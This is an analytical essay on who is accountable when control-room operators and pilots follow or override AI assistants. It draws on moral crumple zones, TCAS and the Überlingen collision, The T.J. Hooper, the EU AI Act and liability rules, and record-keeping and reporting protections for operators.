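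Elish (2019) warns in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame may fall on the operator regardless of how the rules are meant to assign it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame for an accident, despite having had little control over it, and so protects the technical system and the organisations behind it. Her cases include Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after iced-over speed sensors caused the autopilot to disconnect and the crew stalled the aircraft. The cases show how such blame can arise, but they can't show how often it does, because Elish chose them to illustrate it.

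### An error the operator could not have detected

Suppose the assistant in the invented control room recommends reconnecting a substation. The operator checks the meter on the affected line and runs the load-flow program, and both indicate that the line can carry the extra load. She reconnects the substation, the line overloads and 200,000 homes lose power. Investigators later find that the assistant, the meter and the program all took their data from the same sensor, which was reading 20% too low.

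If accountability stays with whoever made the decision, this operator must answer for it. That is reasonable if answering means explaining what she saw and did. Punishing her would achieve nothing, because a careful operator in the same position would do the same.

EASA's guidance distinguishes acceptable reliance on a tool from unacceptable overreliance by whether the end user has the capacity to oversee it, and EASA expects applicants to test that end users can. An operator whose sources all depend on one sensor cannot oversee the tool when that sensor is wrong. The people who designed the control room's information and approved the tool are therefore responsible for the failure, rather than the operator.

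The pilots' associations' complete formula, which matches accountability to authority, control and understanding, works better than the slogan that accountability should match authority. This operator had full authority to refuse the advice but no means of understanding that it was wrong, so the slogan would wrongly hold her accountable.

As Elish's warning suggests, managers and journalists may settle on operator error before anyone finds the sensor fault. Investigators can see in the log within minutes that the operator pressed "accept", but they may need weeks to find the fault. The idea of a moral crumple zone doesn't establish who should be held accountable, though, and careless use of it could excuse an operator who ignored good evidence.

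If a separate meter beside the screen showed the problem, however, and the operator had four quiet minutes and recent training in using the meter, she should explain why she didn't look at it. Even so, one miss doesn't prove carelessness, because an operator who catches 95% of such errors will still miss one in 20.

Investigators can ask whether a competent colleague with the same screens, workload and time would have caught the error. Tests with seeded faults make this question much easier to answer. If 28 of 40 colleagues missed a similar fault in the simulator, the organisation already knew that its operators could not reliably catch it, and treating the accident as one person's failing would be unfair. If only two of the 40 missed it, investigators have more reason to ask what this operator did differently.

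### From verifying advice to justifying a refusal

While an assistant is unproven, a prudent operator verifies its advice before following it. If she follows wrong advice without checking, people will ask why she trusted it. After several years of good results, refusing the advice becomes unusual, and the operator's duty shifts from verifying the advice to justifying any departure from it.

As the assistant improves, operators can go from having to justify following its advice to having to justify overriding it, without anyone deciding on the change. During the transition, they risk blame for either choice, and after an accident a lawyer can ask why they followed the advice or why they overrode it, depending on the outcome. Aviation went through the same reversal with collision-avoidance advice, but the authorities eventually put in writing which duty applied.

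Large airliners carry TCAS, a device that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates whether they are about to collide. It is conventional software, not AI. When a possible collision is close, typically 15 to 35 seconds away, TCAS issues a "resolution advisory" such as "climb" or "descend". If both aircraft have TCAS, the devices coordinate so that when one crew gets "climb", the other gets "descend".

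In the Überlingen collision of 2002, the Tupolev's TCAS issued an advisory to climb seven seconds after the controller had told the crew to descend. The co-pilot pointed out the contradiction, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The cargo plane's crew followed their own TCAS advisory to descend, and the two aircraft collided 36 seconds after the advisories.

The Tupolev's crew had some support for following the controller over TCAS. Their flight manual described carrying out the controller's instructions correctly as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. The German investigators found that international, national and company rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The controller was in a weak position to detect the conflict because he was working two stations while a colleague rested, maintenance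 had disabled part of his equipment, and his screen did not show the TCAS advisories the crews were receiving.

In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation body, changed its procedures to require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. The EU's rules of the air require the same. A pilot may depart from the advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

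The EU rules also change the controller's duties. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to alter the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. When an aircraft leaves its clearance to follow an advisory, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from the other aircraft affected. Regulators reassigned both authority and accountability in writing so that everyone involved could act on the change.

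TCAS was well suited to a rule requiring pilots to follow its advisories. It performs one narrow task, pilots have too little time to check its advice, and it has up-to-date information that the controller lacks. It also coordinates the two aircraft's maneuvers, so one crew's refusal can defeat the other crew's correct response. An assistant that recommends diversion airports has few of these features. Its recommendations depend on many considerations, pilots usually have minutes to decide, and they may know something it has omitted. A better average record alone would therefore not justify a TCAS-style rule for it.

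If an organisation requires operators to follow an assistant, it should specify when that duty applies and when it ends, such as when a sensor is damaged or during a type of outage the assistant was never tested on. It also has to stop calling the tool advisory, and it should be accountable for any wrong advice that operators follow because the procedure requires them to.

Courts have differed over whom to punish after such conflicts. In 2001, a trainee controller in Japan confused two Japan Airlines jets and told the wrong one to descend. Its crew obeyed him instead of TCAS, and the violent manoeuvre that avoided a collision injured about 100 people. Japanese courts convicted the trainee and his supervisor, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 2010. After Überlingen, a Swiss court in 2007 convicted four managers at Skyguide, the company that employed the controller. The Swiss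 case shows that managers can also be held responsible, although a loose reading of Elish might suggest that blame always falls on the nearest operator.

### The duty to provide an available device

Better assistants could also change the organisation's duties. If a dependable assistant would have prevented an accident, people may ask why the airline or grid company didn't have one. An American appeals court considered a similar question in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932).

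In March 1928, two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast. A gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast warnings of worsening weather, but neither tug had a working receiver. Other tugs on the same route had heard the forecasts and taken shelter.

Judge Learned Hand ruled that the tugs' owner could not defend itself by pointing out that most tug companies did not supply radio receivers. He reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new safety device and that the courts must decide what prudence requires. Suitable radios were cheap and reasonably reliable, and the court held the owner liable because the tugs were unseaworthy without them. Any radios on board had been the masters' personal property, but the owner had the duty to provide working ones.

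An airline could one day lose a similar case for flying without an assistant. It has better defences today, because it can't install equipment that its regulator hasn't approved, and few assistants have a record comparable to that of radio in 1932. The precedent also comes from American maritime law, which courts elsewhere don't have to follow.

Hand later proposed comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose an assistant costs a grid company €400,000 a year and would prevent one €60 million blackout every 100 years, an expected saving of €600,000 a year. On those figures, not using it looks careless. If operators who follow its wrong advice also cause €250,000 of damage a year, the net saving falls to €350,000, which is less than the assistant costs. A court applying *The T.J. Hooper* to an AI assistant would therefore need evidence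 about the harm the tool adds as well as the harm it prevents.

Providing the device also doesn't settle whether the operator must obey it. A tug master with a radio would have heard a forecast and then decided for himself whether to shelter. The court required the owner to make the information available, a much weaker requirement than pilots face with TCAS.

### Duties at three stages

The table shows how duties could change as an assistant improves. "Law" marks binding rules, some of which cover only one industry or take effect later. "Argument" marks duties that this evidence supports but that no general law yet imposes.

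| | Unproven | Reliable within a known domain | Better than the operator on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Argument: verify advice before following it | Argument: follow advice within the domain unless independent evidence contradicts it | Argument: be ready to justify a refusal. Law: follow TCAS resolution advisories unless this would endanger the aircraft (EU) |
| Organisation | Law: train crews and manage safety risks (aviation). Argument: keep the original instruments and test the operator's check | Argument: state in writing when operators should follow the advice and when they should not | Argument: answer for errors caused by its own instruction to follow. Law: provide devices that prudence requires, as the courts decide (US) |
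| Maker | Law: compensate people injured by a defective product (EU). Argument: publish known errors and limits | Law: the same. Argument: give notice of every model update | Law: the same. Argument: look for and disclose the rare, severe errors that remain |
| Regulator | Law: take the AI Act's requirements into account in new aviation rules (EU). Argument: limit the tool to less critical tasks | Argument: approve a specific domain and check the evidence for it | Argument: decide whether operators must follow the advice, and write the exceptions |

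Few of the operator's duties are set out in law. Outside special cases such as TCAS, no general rule defines when an operator's duty to verify the assistant's advice becomes a duty to justify refusing it. Unless the organisation or regulator sets such a rule, a court may have to decide after an accident, knowing how the advice turned out.

An assistant can also be at different stages for different tasks. It may beat operators on routine congestion but be unproven when two major lines are out of service. The organisation should therefore assign duties for each set of conditions, because duties based on average performance would require operators to defer to the assistant even where it is weakest.

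### European law in October 2026

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. Whether a grid assistant is high-risk depends largely on whether its failure would endanger people or property. A company can't assume that a tool is exempt because it only advises.

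If the assistant is high-risk under the EU AI Act, Article 14 requires its maker to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the assistant to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the assistant and keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months.

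The two articles put duties on the maker and the organisation to make oversight possible, but neither creates a personal duty for the operator to catch errors. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that accountability stays entirely with the operator. A grid company that gave one person 60 recommendations an hour would find it hard to argue that it had supported that person's oversight.

The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July. Duties for systems classified by their use, such as those in electricity supply, now start on 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products already subject to EU safety law start on 2 August 2028.

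The AI Act reaches aviation by a separate route. Article 108 amends EU aviation law so that new aviation rules must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2, and EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 in response to that section. Section 2 includes Article 14, which requires the maker to enable human oversight. The organisation's duty to train and support the people who carry out that oversight is in Article 26, which belongs to Section 3, so it enters aviation law less directly. For that training and support, pilots and controllers have to rely on aviation's existing rules on training and safety management, or on whatever EASA adds.

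EASA published the NPA on 10 November 2025, and AVweb reports that a second proposal will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation. Until both become law, existing certification and operating rules govern a cockpit assistant.

Those rules leave the captain in charge. ECA's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* (2025) lists the EU provisions that make the captain responsible for the safety of the aircraft and its occupants and allow deviations from rules in an emergency. Airlines are also liable under the Montreal Convention, which covers most international flights. If a passenger is killed or injured in an accident, the airline is liable for up to about $200,000 without any proof of fault. To avoid liability above that amount, it has to prove that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely responsible.

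The EU's new Product Liability Directive will change the maker's position for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective assistant will not have to prove that its maker was careless. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the assistant was defective or that the defect caused the injury, a court may presume either one if the claimant shows that it is likely.

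The directive also prevents a maker from reducing its liability to a victim by arguing that someone else contributed to the harm. If defective advice and a pilot's failure to catch it both contribute to an injury, the maker still owes the passenger full compensation, although it may try to recover part of this from the airline. The argument that the pilot remains the decision-maker will therefore be a weak defence against an injured passenger's claim.

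The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not commercial losses such as a factory's lost production during a blackout or damage to an airliner. Contracts and national law will determine who bears those losses. The European Commission had also proposed a directive on fault-based claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The United States and grid control rooms

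American aviation law assigns responsibility in similar terms. Under Federal Aviation Regulation 91.3, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and is the final authority over it. Regulation 91.123 permits a pilot to deviate from an air traffic control clearance in response to a TCAS resolution advisory. The EU's rule imposes a duty instead, although under Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, pilots should also respond to advisories.

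The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) advises against treating AI like a person, since doing so confuses who is responsible. This advice helps to reject the excuse that "the AI decided", but not to divide responsibility between the pilot, the airline and the developer, which is the harder task with an advisory tool.

In the United States, companies rather than individual operators are responsible for keeping the power grid reliable. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the companies that run the grid. One requires a transmission company to act to keep its area reliable, and another requires it to staff its control room with certified operators. Regulators can fine the company more than $1 million per violation per day, and individual operators can lose their certification.

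These standards became mandatory after the blackout of August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people. At FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, the alarm software failed early that afternoon without the operators knowing, and for more than an hour they took the absence of alarms as a sign that the grid was healthy. Neighbouring organisations telephoned about problems on FirstEnergy's lines, but the operators' screens seemed to show none.

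Those operators had some independent evidence from the telephone calls, so they were less helpless than the operator with the faulty sensor. Still, the American and Canadian investigators found failings that no single shift could have corrected. FirstEnergy had not adequately trimmed the trees near its lines, and it had no procedure to ensure that operators learned when their monitoring tools failed. If an AI assistant replaced the alarm software, the company would face the same risk and, under NERC's approach, would be accountable for it.

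### Records for an investigation

To judge whether an operator should have caught an error, an investigator has to know what the operator saw. ECA and IFALPA therefore want investigators to be able to reliably reconstruct what a person was shown at any given time, "without bias from the learning model". The organisation has to store the original output, because asking a language model the same question again may produce a different answer, and asking it to explain the first answer may produce a plausible explanation unrelated to how it produced that answer.

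For each recommendation, an organisation should keep:

- the exact text and images on the operator's screen, with the time they appeared
- the input data, its age and its source
- the versions of the model, its instructions and any documents it searched
- the alternatives that the tool considered but did not display
- the operator's response, including any evidence the operator opened and any reason given
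- the procedure, staffing and workload at the time.

The list should also cover cases where the assistant gives no warning. If it fails to warn of an overload, there is no recommendation to attach a record to, so the system should save its inputs and status at regular intervals. Investigators can then tell whether it had the data and missed the problem, had no data, or had stopped running. FirstEnergy's operators lacked that kind of status information while the alarms were down.

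Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle. If the invented control room saved five megabytes for each of its 10,000 recommendations a year, it would need 50 gigabytes annually, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Live grid measurements would take more space. Keeping the records for only the AI Act's six-month minimum could be a mistake, because some errors take longer to appear. For example, a diversion adviser that wrongly hides short runways might do so for years before a crew needs one.

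Halldale quotes EASA as saying that its proposed rules would require traceable records to support oversight, investigations and safety improvement. Operators may reasonably fear that records collected for one of these purposes will be used for another. ECA and IFALPA want pilots' operational data kept out of criminal and administrative proceedings against individuals. They are even more cautious about eye-tracking and heart-rate data, which they say should never be used for surveillance or punishment.

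A complete ban on using records in court could hurt operators too. The operator who relied on the faulty sensor needs the record to prove that every source on her screen agreed. EU law on air accident investigations bars the use of sensitive recordings and witness statements for purposes other than safety, unless the competent authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to future investigations. A grid company could follow the same principle by giving the records to a safety team outside the operators' line of management and stating who may request them and on what grounds.

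### Protection for operators who report errors

Many of the errors an organisation most needs to hear about leave no obvious trace. An operator may accept a plan and realise an hour later that it was wrong, although the grid kept running and no alarm sounded. If she reports the error, the developer can fix the fault before it causes a blackout, but she also admits that her own check failed.

ECA argues that pilots sometimes take the blame for failures of the wider system, and that fear of legal consequences can deter them from acting decisively in unclear situations. It calls for confidential reporting channels run by regulators, legal protection for whistleblowers, and investigations that focus on improving the system. ECA represents pilots, so it has an interest in limiting their exposure, but an organisation that wants people to report problems has good reason to agree with it.

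EU aviation law already provides some of this protection through Regulation 376/2014, which requires pilots, controllers and others to report certain safety occurrences within 72 hours. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of these reports, except for wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a grave failure of professional care. An honest failure to notice wrong advice would normally fall well outside those exceptions. The protection is incomplete because national criminal law still applies.

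The United States offers a narrower form of protection. Pilots and controllers can report to a system that NASA runs independently of the FAA. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person filed a report within ten days, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. Both systems reward early reports, which could reveal a faulty update to an AI assistant before many people have followed its advice.

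Regulation 376/2014 doesn't cover power grids, so a European grid company would have to write similar protection into its own rules or employment contracts. It should do this before the assistant enters service, and state whether managers may use acceptance logs, response times or seeded-fault results in disciplinary cases. If it leaves this open, operators may come to see every press of "accept" as evidence against them, which would make them less willing to report acceptances they regret.
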